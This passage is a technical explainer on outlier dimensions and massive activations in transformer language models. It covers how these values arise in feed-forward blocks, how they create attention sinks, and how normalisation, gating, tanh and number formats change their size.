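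### Why raw ranges mislead

Suppose two states share an outlier of 132, and their other 4,095 coordinates have size 1, with signs that are unrelated between the two states. Their cosine similarity, the dot product divided by both lengths, is about 0.81, which is the outlier's share of the squared length. By this measure the states look very similar. Even if every other coordinate had the opposite sign in the second state, the cosine would still be 0.62. Euclidean distance has a similar problem, because changing the outlier by 10% moves the state about as far as reversing the signs of 44 ordinary coordinates.

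Real models can be even more lopsided. *All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) found that in two of the last layers of XLNet, a language model of BERT's generation, a single coordinate accounted for about 99% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. In the final layer, the dominant coordinate had a mean of 180, while the others had a mean near zero and a standard deviation of 0.77. After one coordinate was removed from that layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the original ones.

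They also zeroed individual coordinates in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. The coordinates that dominated the cosine were much less dominant in their effect on the predictions. This is compatible with the damage Kovaleva and colleagues saw when they disabled outliers in all layers at once, because a coordinate can be important and still matter far less than a 99% share of the cosine suggests.

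An outlier coordinate makes cosine similarity more misleading if its value varies between vectors. A constant outlier pushes all cosines towards 1, but the other coordinates still determine how the cosines differ. A varying outlier dominates those differences too. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested 19 similarity measures on sentence vectors from 19 models against human judgements and other labels. In the nine models where one coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance, comparing the rank order of coordinates gave a correlation with the labels that was on average 0.053 higher than the cosine's. In the other ten, no measure had a usable advantage. Parupudi averaged token states for some models and used the last token's state for others, so the 1% threshold may not apply to individual token states.

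Raw ranges can also change a lot without a comparable change in what a model does. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, trained language models with 290 million parameters. In the standard model, the largest coordinate had an average magnitude 28.3 times that of the median coordinate. Adding query-key normalisation reduced the ratio to 6.8, yet all the models in the comparison had perplexities between 55.4 and 57.7. Vemula calls the large coordinate a massive activation, but in the standard model it was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it is an outlier dimension in the sense used here.

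The raw range of a residual coordinate is therefore not comparable to that of a convolutional channel. After training, batch normalisation is a fixed linear step, so when an activation rises from 1 to 200, the next convolution receives that increase multiplied by a constant. When a residual coordinate rises by the same amount, normalisation shrinks all the other coordinates of the block's input, and a gain of 0.006 may then remove most of the rise itself. Raw units are somewhat arbitrary in ReLU networks too. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten, and dividing its outgoing weights by ten, widens its range tenfold without changing the network's output.

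### Better units

Measuring the state after normalisation and gain shows how far a prompt changes what a block receives. This measurement discounts outliers that the gain suppresses, and each coordinate has a known limit of $\sqrt{d}$ times its gain. However, it omits the length of the residual stream vector, which matters because later blocks have more difficulty changing the direction of a longer vector. The scale is also specific to one block, since every block has its own gains, and outliers that the gain creates can still dominate distances.

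Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardising each coordinate, which means subtracting its mean over a sample of text and dividing by its standard deviation. A coordinate that varies between 170 and 190 then counts no more than one that varies between $-1$ and 1. However, standardising also inflates coordinates that barely vary and have no effect on the model, and the results depend on the sample. Geirhos and colleagues compared whole states of Inception-V1 by the rank order of their coordinates, which requires no sample. But ranks don't show whether an activation exceeded its natural maximum by 1% or by a factor of ten.

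Another way to compare two states is to run the next block on both and compare its outputs. Each coordinate then counts only as much as the block's weights respond to it, which is closer to what matters for behaviour. This comparison can miss information that passes unchanged through the stream to a later block, and it can hide large changes in the attention scores when the softmax is saturated. The effect of a given change also depends on the rest of the state and, for attention, on the other tokens.

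To test the range claim, it is probably best to divide a neuron's highest activation under optimised inputs by its natural maximum and compare this ratio between the two kinds of network. A feed-forward neuron's activation already reflects the normalisation, the gain and the block's input weights, and the ratio stays the same when a ReLU unit is rescaled as described above. For CaffeNet's goldfish unit, the ratio is 1.79. For a residual coordinate centred on 180, by contrast, a rise to 200 gives a ratio of only 1.11, even if ordinary text never moves the coordinate by more than 2. The ratio is also unstable for neurons whose natural maximum is close to zero, and it doesn't measure how much the extra activation changes the model's output.

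## Massive activations: how a few values become thousands of times larger than the rest

A *massive activation* is an extreme value at one token and one coordinate of the residual stream. The same coordinate may be 0.2 at one token and 2,600 at another. This difference doesn't show that inputs can push a transformer's states far from their usual range, because most prompts produce nearly the same extreme values, and normalisation scales them down before the next block uses them.

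### Sizes and locations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave the first systematic account of these values in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. They call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. When they ran short sentences through Llama 2 7B, at most four of the about 40,000 residual-stream values in a middle layer were massive.

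| Model | Largest | Second | Third | Fourth | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 0.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 50.5 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 0.3 |

In Llama 2 70B, some values exceeded 15,000. Each model's massive values appear in fixed coordinates, which are 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B. In that model, they occur at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token. Mixtral has them at the first token, at punctuation, and at a few words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" and "of".

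The coordinates with massive activations are different from the outlier dimensions in the previous section. Sun, Chen and colleagues used the thresholds of Dettmers and colleagues and found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in the 13B model, none of which had massive activations.

Newer models have massive activations too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found them in Llama 3 8B and in two sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also reports them in the reasoning model QwQ-32B, Ministral 3 3B and a small Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Even in the small Llama 3.2 1B, the values reach about 400. They are not inevitable, though, since the largest value Qiu and colleagues saw in Qwen3-Next was 38.5.

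### How one feed-forward block produces them

Massive activations appear suddenly. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of the 64 blocks, which is the second feed-forward block, writes them into the additive stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call this a step-up block. The stream then carries the values forward, and later blocks typically change them by only 0.1 to 1%. Block 62 cancels them by writing values of similar size and opposite sign. Qwen3 8B shows the same pattern, with a step-up at block 14 of 72 and cancellation at blocks 70 and 72.

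A feed-forward block can produce such a jump because each neuron in a gated block multiplies two projections of the same input. Let $n$ be the normalised state, with the gain folded into the weights so that $n$ has length $\sqrt{d}$. Neuron $i$ projects $n$ onto a gate vector $g_i$ and a second vector $u_i$, and it writes to coordinate $k$ of the stream with weight $D_{ki}$. The block's output at that coordinate is

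$$F(n)_k = \sum_i D_{ki}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot n)\,(u_i \cdot n).$$

Sun, Canziani and colleagues checked the step-up block of Llama 2 7B on 1,024 sentences and found that, at tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU altered the gate values very little. Leaving SiLU out gives

$$F(n)_k \approx \sum_i D_{ki}\,(g_i \cdot n)(u_i \cdot n) = n^\top S_k\, n,$$

where $S_k$ is a symmetric matrix that depends only on the weights. Any symmetric matrix can be split into perpendicular directions $s_j$ of length 1, each with a strength $\lambda_j$ (its eigenvectors and eigenvalues), so that

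$$n^\top S_k\, n = \sum_j \lambda_j\,(s_j \cdot n)^2.$$

For most coordinates, no single strength stands out. For the few coordinates that develop massive activations, one strength $\lambda$ is far larger than all the others, and only its direction $s$ matters. Since $n$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, its projection on $s$ is $\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. Therefore

$$F(n)_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot n)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta.$$

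The last line of the published derivation omits the square.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 5 and $d$ is 4,096. A projection of 5 on the trigger direction $s$ gives an output of 125, a projection of 10 gives 500, and one of 20 gives 2,000. The largest possible projection is 64, which gives 20,480. Most tokens have states nearly perpendicular to $s$, so the block adds little to these coordinates. As a token's state turns towards $s$, the output grows with the square of the projection, up to the fixed limit $\lambda d$.

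The affected coordinates also have nearly the same trigger direction, so they become massive together and in a fixed ratio. The older measurements in Llama 2 7B fit this well. The two largest values have a ratio of 1.69 and the next two a ratio of 1.68, although the first pair is more than three times as large as the second. The first pair presumably belongs to the first token and the second to a full stop or line break.

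It is unclear how the late blocks subtract the right amount to cancel the massive values. They receive a normalised copy of the state, which reflects the size of those values only indirectly, for instance in how small the other coordinates have become. If an unusual prompt made a value of 2,622 a tenth larger and a late block still subtracted the usual amount, about 260 would remain. No experiment described here tested this.

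### From the trigger direction to a single coordinate

Mao and colleagues dispute part of this account. They compared the gate values before and after SiLU at the first token in six models. In Llama 2 7B, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so dropping SiLU from the formula is reasonable there. The similarity was only 0.23 in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 0.30 in QwQ-32B.

That is a fair objection to the general formula but less damaging to its conclusion. The comparison covers thousands of neurons, while the quadratic growth needs an open gate only at the few neurons that write the massive values. Mao and colleagues themselves arrive at a quadratic without assuming that all the gates are open. They let one coordinate of the block's input take the value $x$ and hold the others fixed. As $x$ grows, a neuron whose gate weight for that coordinate is positive has a SiLU output that grows in proportion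 to $x$, and its second projection does too. A neuron with a negative gate weight contributes less and less. The output therefore approaches

$$F \approx x^2\, y^*,$$

where the vector $y^*$ depends only on the weights. Normalisation limits $x$ in a real forward pass, so the limit describes the tendency and not an attainable extreme.

With SiLU, the sign of $s \cdot n$ matters. A state pointing directly away from $s$ closes the gate and produces almost no output, whereas the formula $\lambda(s \cdot n)^2$ alone would give it the same output as a state pointing along $s$.

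In Llama 3.2 1B, coordinate 894 of the block's input is the decisive one. Mao and colleagues made prompts of five random tokens. In the prompt they describe in detail, this coordinate was 8.8 at the first token and between $-0.8$ and 1.0 at the others, while every other coordinate of the first token's input was below 2 in absolute value. When coordinate 894 is large, almost all of the output comes from a single neuron, whose outgoing weights have the same pattern as the massive activations.

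They also fed the block random vectors with a few very large entries. These produced massive activations when the largest entry was at coordinate 894, but not when it was at coordinate 0 or 1742. Drawing the vectors from distributions with more extreme values raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400. The vectors did not come from prompts, so the experiment shows how the weights respond to such inputs, but not whether a user could produce them.

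The other five models have a similar coordinate, though two or three neurons are usually involved. A high value triggers the block in the Llama models, and a low value triggers it in the two Qwen-based models and Ministral. In Llama 2 7B, one of the neurons involved is number 7890. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, identified the same neuron using a different method. They noticed that its incoming weight vectors are unusually long, and that its outgoing weights are nearly zero except at a few coordinates such as 2533.

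However, coordinate 894 probably doesn't control the whole phenomenon alone. Mao and colleagues overwrote this coordinate at the first token in ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. The first token normally received 89% of the attention, and it still received about that much when the coordinate was set anywhere from its normal 8.8 down to $-2.5$. Its share fell to about 46% only at $-7.5$ and below. The coordinate can apparently force the block off, but setting it to zero is not enough, so other coordinates of the first token's state probably help to open the gate. Part of the remaining 46% is an artefact of the average, which includes the first token's attention to itself. In a ten-token sentence, spreading attention evenly would give the first token 29%.

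*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the normalisation step a larger role. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations emerge at layer 7. The first token's state there is concentrated in coordinates with a large normalisation gain, so the vector that enters the feed-forward block is much longer for this token than for the others. The block then amplifies it further. Shi and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward block is the main cause and that the normalisation step affects the size of the activations. This is compatible with the quadratic formula, which includes the gain in $s$ and $\lambda$.

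### Why the first token triggers the block

The first token in a sequence can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head and the attention block reduces to a fixed matrix multiplication. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in early layers this matrix turns the states of very different tokens towards the trigger direction.

Li and colleagues explain why later tokens don't develop massive activations. Each later token receives an average of several value vectors, and an average of unrelated vectors is shorter than the vectors themselves. If 16 unrelated vectors of equal length get equal weights, their average is about a quarter as long as each one. The first token's value vector isn't averaged with others, so it keeps its full length. Using random tokens in Llama 2 7B, they measured how much each coordinate varied between prompts after this averaging. The variation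 was highest at the first position and fell sharply at later ones.

One test of this explanation changed the attention mask so that a token in the middle of the prompt could attend only to itself. Later tokens then attended heavily to it, as they normally do to the first token. Multiplying the difference between the token's attention output and the average output had the same effect, but multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not. The lack of averaging across tokens therefore matters more than the token's position number or the length of its vector.

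Both experiments alter the network's computation, which a user can't do, but a prompt that repeats one token can have the same effect. If the prompt contains only that token and the model, like Llama, marks positions only by rotating queries and keys, then all the value vectors in the first attention block are identical. Any weighted average of them is that same vector, so every position leaves the block in the same state. The feed-forward block processes each position separately, which keeps the states equal, and the same reasoning applies to every later block. Apart from rounding errors, every copy therefore has the internal state that the token would have in first position. If the token triggers massive activations there, a prompt of 1,000 copies has them at every position.

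When other text comes before the copies, they only approach this state, because their averages also include that text's value vectors. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Yona, Shumailov and others, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, which found that unusually strong feed-forward neurons also drive massive activations on repeated tokens. They give the same reason, namely that averaging identical tokens doesn't reduce the variation.

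Punctuation can be processed like a first token without being repeated. In early layers, the embeddings of full stops and line breaks point in nearly the same direction as the gain vector, so they are unusually long after normalisation. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, many heads then make such a token attend mostly to itself, even mid-passage. Its attention output is then close to the result of the fixed matrix multiplication applied to a first token, and its state turns towards the same trigger direction.

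GPT-2, an older language model, reaches a similar result through its positional embeddings. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, show that the first feed-forward block turns the vector for position 1 into massive activations. They tested 300 passages of 40 tokens each from ordinary language, mathematics and code. In the middle and later layers, tokens in the second half of a passage gave the first token 56.3% of their attention. Replacing the first position's vector with the second's cut this to 1.7%, while erasing the first token's own embedding left it at 56.1%. A user's choice of first word therefore has almost no influence on the effect in this model.

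### How much an input controls

Massive activations are hard to avoid in most models because almost any token produces them when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary in first position and counted how many produced massive activations. The share ranged from 98.40% in the two Qwen2.5 models to 99.93% in the two Qwen3 models, with the Llama models at 99.65% or slightly more. The same tokens rarely produced massive activations in later positions.

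The exceptions are mostly characters from scripts that are rare in the training text. Their embeddings are still close to their random initial values. Llama 2 7B has 113 exceptions among its 32,000 tokens, and Qwen2.5 7B has 2,477 among 152,064. A user could avoid massive activations at the first position by starting a prompt with one of these tokens, but the counts don't show whether a later token would then produce them instead.

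Results on Mistral-7B suggest that a user can change both the location and the number of massive activations. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) report in *House of Cards* that they appear at the first full stop if the prompt has no start token, a special marker that many programs place before the text. With the marker in front, the massive activations move to it and disappear from the full stop. When the researchers inserted the marker after the full stop instead, both tokens had them. In Llama 2, by contrast, the first position matters rather than the marker itself. Sun, Chen and colleagues list Mistral-7B among the models with massive activations at the first token, so the two accounts disagree, perhaps because the prompts or model versions differed.

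Inputs have much less influence on the size of these values. Across 100 passages of 4,096 tokens, the largest value in Llama 2 7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the mean. The second-largest averaged $-1,507$ with a standard deviation of 83, also 5.5%. Equal percentages are expected if the two values share a trigger direction, because a small change in the state's projection on that direction multiplies both by the same factor. In Llama 2 13B, the variation was about 1%.

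The formula allows much larger differences. Because the output depends on the square of the projection, a 5.5% variation in the output implies only about 2.8% in the projection. The values are steady because ordinary first tokens reach the block with nearly the same projection. The block still responds to changes in the projection, so a prompt that aligned the state more closely with the trigger direction would raise the output. These measurements used ordinary text, and nobody searched for such a prompt, so 2,557 plus a few standard deviations isn't an upper limit.

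Sun, Chen and colleagues then tested whether the remaining variation matters. They edited the residual stream at the layer where massive activations first appear, then ran the later layers as usual. When they set the massive values to their averages, Llama 2 7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 5.47, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests moved from 68.95% to 68.94%. Setting the same values to zero made perplexity infinite and cut accuracy to 36.75%. In the 13B model, zeroing them raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did not worsen performance.

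The model thus needs the massive activations to be present but hardly depends on their natural fluctuations. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to a network's biases. The test with averages covers only the variation that ordinary text produces, so it doesn't show what a much larger or smaller value would do.

Models can also depend heavily on the few weights that produce massive activations. Oh and colleagues took the block that creates these activations, found its five neurons with the largest values at the start token, and set their incoming weights to zero. This changed about 0.00004% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 405B but raised average perplexity on three text collections from 3.6 to 1,135. When they instead kept those five neurons and zeroed the incoming weights of all the others in the block, perplexity rose only to 5.8. Other designs are less fragile. For instance, Mixtral's performance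 declined considerably when they disabled 50 such neurons, but the model did not break down completely.

The experiments zeroed states and weights by editing them directly, so neither shows that a prompt could break a model in this way. A prompt that suppresses the massive activation at one token may create one elsewhere.

### What the next block reads

The raw values from Llama 2 7B show how much normalisation changes the picture. Suppose one token has values of 2,622 and 1,547 in size, and that the other 4,094 coordinates are so small that they hardly affect the length. The length of the state is then

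$$\sqrt{2{,}622^2 + 1{,}547^2} \approx 3{,}044,$$

and RMSNorm divides every coordinate by $3{,}044/\sqrt{4{,}096}$, or about 47.6. Before the gain, the two large values become 55.1 and 32.5, and an ordinary coordinate of 0.2 becomes 0.004.

If 802 and 477 also belong to a single token, the pair has a length of 933, so the divisor is 14.6 and the normalised values are 55.0 and 32.7. The two pairs differ more than threefold in the stream but are almost identical in the block's input. If a prompt could double the larger pair, its normalised values would stay at 55.1 and 32.5, and the main change would be that an ordinary coordinate falls from 0.004 to 0.002.

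This is a much more extreme form of the rescaling effect of outlier dimensions. If the other coordinates have a root mean square of 0.5, their combined length is 32, about 1% of the length of the whole state. Almost everything that distinguishes one first token from another lies in that 1%. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the states of tokens with massive activations pointed in various directions before the step-up block but had cosine similarities close to 1 after it. Similarly, Shi and colleagues found that the first token's state in Qwen3-4B kept nearly the same direction and length across tasks and through the middle layers.

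The gain then rescales the coordinates. Li and colleagues report that, after normalisation in the next layer of Llama 2 7B, coordinate 2533 of the first token has a size of 1.26, while the average coordinate has a size of 0.0048. The 1.26 is so far below 33 or 55 that it presumably includes the gain, which would then be only a few hundredths at that coordinate. After this reduction, the coordinate is still 263 times the average.

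The calculation also suggests why zeroing the massive values does so much damage. Without them, the divisor falls from 47.6 to about 0.5, so every other coordinate of the token's normalised state becomes roughly 95 times larger. The next block then receives a strong signal about the token's identity instead of the usual nearly constant vector.

Ordinary text already takes this coordinate to a normalised value of 55, which is 86% of the ceiling of 64, so no prompt could raise it by more than about 16%. Randomly oriented states would stay far below that ceiling. The raw value in the stream has a separate and probably much higher ceiling, but raising the raw value further would barely change the input to the next block.

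### How a constant state becomes an attention sink

An *attention sink* is a token that attracts much of the attention regardless of its meaning. In Llama 2 7B, starting in the layer after the massive activations appear, attention concentrates on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

The nearly constant state explains how a head can learn to do this. A head computes a token's key by multiplying its normalised state by a matrix. If only two coordinates of that state matter, the key is approximately a fixed combination of two rows of the matrix, so it is almost the same in every prompt. Training can then adjust the head's queries so that most of them point towards this key. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in heads with attention sinks, the queries of other tokens are closer to the sink's key than to the keys of ordinary tokens. In the other heads, they are not, and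 attention depends more on the content of the text.

The scores in Llama 2 7B match this description. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that scores between ordinary tokens tended to be negative, while the average scores for tokens with massive activations were slightly positive, a gap large enough to give those tokens most of the attention.

The sink's value vector is almost constant too. Let $v_s$ be that vector, $p$ the weight the sink receives, and $m$ the weighted average of the other tokens' values. The head's output is

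$$o = p\,v_s + (1-p)\,m.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the ordinary text contributes only a tenth of the average, so a change in $m$ moves the output by a tenth as much. Sun, Chen and colleagues separated the two contributions and found that the part from the sinks was nearly the same for every token that received it and very similar across prompts, so it acts like a constant that the head adds to the stream.

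A prompt can still affect the output by changing the queries, which changes $p$. Reducing $p$ from 0.9 to 0.5 would give the ordinary text five times as much weight. The sink therefore limits the influence of the rest of the prompt only while the queries point towards its key. Some designs have attention sinks without massive activations, as the training experiments in the next section show.

### A wide range with little control

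Ordinary text already produces the huge values, so the natural maximum includes them, and a coordinate that ranges from 0.2 to 2,622 does not support the range claim. A search that raised the coordinate from 0.2 to 2,600 would only reach a value that the first word of almost any prompt already produces. Even a search that doubled the natural maximum would barely change the next block's input.

Massive activations also don't support the whole-state claim, because they make the reachable states at the first token less varied. Thousands of different first tokens end up in nearly the same normalised state. To produce a different state there in a middle layer, a user would have to find one of the few tokens that don't trigger the step-up block. Each of those tokens gives only one state, because no earlier tokens can change it.

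However, the input does affect which tokens develop massive activations. Depending on its position and context, the same full stop can have an ordinary state or one dominated by two coordinates, and it can attract little attention or most of it. A run of repeated tokens can spread the unusual state over a whole prompt. In ordinary text, the first token often has this state, but hundreds of tokens rarely have it at once, so samples of such text may miss behaviour that occurs when they do.

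Gradient-based searches could also miss a trigger. In the formula $\lambda(s \cdot n)^2$, the gradient with respect to the projection $s \cdot n$ is $2\lambda(s \cdot n)$, so it is 20 times smaller at a projection of 1 than at a projection of 20. A closed SiLU gate shrinks it further. An optimiser that starts from an ordinary token may make almost no progress through small changes, even though a different token or a repeated one would make the activation thousands of times larger.

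## Architectural changes that shrink or enlarge the extremes

The size of a transformer's most extreme activations depends heavily on its design and training. In one set of experiments, these choices changed the largest activation from 92 in one model to 42,365 in another, though both predicted text about equally well. The largest activation is therefore a poor measure of how much the input controls a model's internal states.

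### One model, many recipes

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, changing one feature at a time. They report a budget of 100 billion tokens per model, although their listed settings, 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens, come to only 10 billion. They ran the trained models on ordinary web text and recorded perplexity, the largest activation and the share of heads with an attention sink. They counted a head as having a sink if an early token received more than 30% of its attention on average.

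| Change to the baseline | Perplexity | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 3,818 | 46% |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 520 | 45% |
| Input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 92 | 42% |
| Tanh in place of normalisation | 10.0 | 153 | 61% |
| Input-dependent gate for each attention channel | 10.0 | 202 | 5% |
| Input-dependent gate for each head | 10.1 | 186 | 6% |
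| One input-dependent gate per token | 10.2 | 316 | 31% |
| Constant gate for each attention channel | 10.1 | 1,922 | 42% |
| Ungated feed-forward blocks | 10.1 | 3,369 | 69% |
| One linear layer as feed-forward block | 12.5 | 688 | 59% |
| Attention blocks only | 10.8 | 637 | 74% |
| Heads of size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 291 | 4% |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 12,275 | 34% |
| Twice as many training tokens | 9.5 | 1,848 | 63% |
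| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 38,470 | 13% |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 42,365 | 8% |
| Loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 7,193 | 1% |

Each setting has only one reported value, so small differences may be due to chance, but a change from 3,818 to 92 is too large to dismiss as noise.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and without it the largest activation more than tripled. A gated feed-forward block multiplies the effects of three matrices, so if each matrix grew by 48%, the block's output would be 3.2 times as large. Such growth hardly raises the training loss, because normalisation largely cancels it before the next block.

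Better-trained models can have larger or smaller extremes. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the learning rate, the two rates that gave the lowest perplexity also gave the largest activations, around 3,800. But doubling the number of training tokens lowered perplexity further and halved the largest activation.

Smaller attention heads probably reduce the extremes by making them less useful. A head has to keep the sink's key separate from all the other keys, and it has much less room to do that in 8 dimensions than in 128.

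In the last three rows, the models received long passages, but only their predictions at later positions counted in training. Attention sinks became rarer, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues attribute to sinks being useful for short-range predictions. A head that needs only nearby words can put its spare attention on the first token. They don't explain why the activations grew about tenfold in two of these runs. One possible reason is that the late blocks normally have to cancel the massive values so the model can predict the word after the first token, but don't have to when that prediction never counts. However, activations reached only 7,193 in the run that counted predictions from position 2,048 to 4,096, so the number of early positions ignored in training doesn't determine the growth by itself.

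### Feed-forward blocks and clipping

The quadratic growth in gated feed-forward blocks explains how massive activations arise in existing Llama models, but the table shows that massive activations can also arise without it. An ungated block, with a smooth function similar to ReLU between two matrices, produced nearly the same maximum as the gated one. Both kinds of block can create a huge value in a single step. Models with linear or attention-only blocks built up their extremes gradually over many layers and reached less than a fifth of the baseline's maximum.

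In 2-billion-parameter models, Qiu and colleagues replaced the SiLU in the gate with a sigmoid. A sigmoid never exceeds 1, so only one of a gated neuron's two factors can still become large. The largest activation fell from 6,000 to 1,300, while the training loss rose from 1.964 to 1.975. When they also added gates to the attention, the sigmoid model's loss was 1.955, slightly lower than that of the SiLU model with the same attention gates, so the sigmoid's effect on the loss depended on the rest of the design.

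A hard clip inside the neuron would impose a stricter limit. Clipping both factors at 7 in magnitude would keep their product from exceeding 49 for any prompt. A residual coordinate could still exceed 49, because the output matrix can add up many neurons.

Clipping the residual stream limits its coordinates directly. In Qiu and colleagues' model without attention gates, clipping at 1,000 raised the loss to 1.970 and made it jump frequently during training.

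### Normalising the output as well as the input

Sandwich normalisation adds a second RMSNorm at the end of every block:

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \mathrm{RMSNorm}\big(F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))\big).$$

With 4,096 coordinates and a gain of 1, the block's normalised output has length 64, so a single block can add at most 64 to a coordinate and cannot cause a jump of thousands. Together, the 64 blocks could add 4,096, but only if every block put its whole output into the same coordinate. In the trained model, the maximum was 520.

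The variant that reached only 92 normalises the input just for the queries and keys. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the massive values serve mainly to influence those two projections. The maximum may also be low because the other parts of each block now receive the stream at its full size, so a value in the thousands would disrupt them. The researchers call this variant a form of sandwich normalisation, which suggests it keeps the normalisation after each block. If so, the 92 doesn't isolate the effect of normalising queries and keys.

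Evidence from released models is mixed. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) reports no massive activations in OLMo-2-7B, an earlier member of the family whose query-key normalisation this variant borrows. Google's Gemma 3 models also normalise queries and keys, and have extra normalisation after each block. But according to Unsloth's *Fine-tune & Run Gemma 3* (2025), activations in the versions from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters exceed 65,504, the largest number that the 16-bit format float16 can hold.

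Owen and colleagues, citing an investigation by Daniel Han of Unsloth, attribute the overflow to interacting normalisation steps and say that the output normalisation itself produces the excessive values. Its learned gain makes this possible. The documentation for the software project Forgather lists four normalisations in each layer of Gemma 3. Each multiplies the normalised coordinates by a gain of $1 + w$, where $w$ is a learned number that starts at zero.

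In a model with 4,096 coordinates, one block would need a multiplier of about 1,024 to add 65,504 to a coordinate. If 64 blocks all wrote to the same coordinate, an average multiplier of 16 would be enough. Output normalisation therefore limits how large a coordinate can get in a trained model, but training determines that limit.

Owen and colleagues also found that the largest activation rises from layer to layer in the Gemma 3 models and in Gemma 2 2B, which has the same extra normalisation. In Llama 2 7B it jumps early and then stays level. If many blocks each add a limited amount, the rise should be gradual.

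### Number formats as a further ceiling

The number format used to store an activation limits how large it can be. *Online Pseudo-average Shifting Attention(PASA) for Robust Low-precision LLM Inference* (2025) lists limits of 448 for an 8-bit format, 65,504 for float16, and about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ for bfloat16 and float32. Float16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but bfloat16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. Near 2,600, neighbouring float16 numbers are 2 apart and neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 16 apart, so adding 5 to a massive activation of that size in bfloat16 can leave it unchanged.

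In float16, a value beyond ±65,504 becomes infinite, and later steps can turn it into an undefined result that ruins the calculation. Some software prevents this by clipping. *Orion* (2026), which runs and trains language models on Apple's Neural Engine, where computation is natively in float16, clips activations to ±65,504 before softmax and layer normalisation. If a value would exceed the limit, the same weights and prompt can therefore produce different internal states on different hardware.

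RMSNorm can overflow float16, whose largest finite value is 65,504, even when every activation is far below that limit. It squares every coordinate and adds the squares, and the square of 256 is already 65,536. *SLaNC* (2024) reports that this sum often overflows float16 in Llama 2 7B on ordinary text, which is why standard software computes it in 32 bits. The paper proposes dividing the state by a fixed number before squaring, so that the sum fits and the normalised result stays the same.

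Designers can also reduce large values during training. While Jamba-1.5, a model that combines attention with another kind of sequence layer, was being trained, some activations gradually reached 4 million at certain tokens. *Jamba-1.5* (2024) reports that this did no harm in bfloat16 but could have caused problems for users whose software supported only float16. The developers added a small penalty on the mean square of the activations. The maximum fell almost at once to between 2,000 and 3,000, with no measurable effect on the model's abilities, and the model scored the same on their tests in float16 as in bfloat16.

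### Tanh in place of normalisation

Dynamic tanh replaces normalisation with a function that acts on each coordinate separately:

$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

The learned number $\alpha$ sets how quickly the curve flattens, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ act as a gain and a bias. Since tanh lies between $-1$ and 1, no output coordinate can exceed $|\gamma| + |\beta|$.

A tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so a large coordinate doesn't shrink the others as it does under normalisation. RMSNorm turns $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ into itself and $(100, 1, 1, 1)$ into about $(2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, a tanh gives about 0.46 for each of the last three coordinates in both cases. A massive activation therefore can't turn the rest of the state into a nearly constant vector, and a model gains less from learning to produce one.

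All three studies that tried this found much smaller extremes, but the effect on performance varied. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the tanh version was as good as the baseline. When Owen and colleagues retrained a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters, the maximum fell from 1,416 to 47, and average accuracy on their tests fell from 50.3% to 49.9%. Qiu and colleagues found a maximum of 73, but the loss rose by 0.259, which raises perplexity by about 30%.

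Differences in learning rate could explain much of the disagreement. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but their tanh version without attention gates trained successfully only at 0.0005. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained both of their models at 0.0003. A tanh model might nearly match the baseline when both use a low learning rate, but do worse when the baseline uses a higher rate that the tanh model can't. However, the model sizes and other settings also differed.

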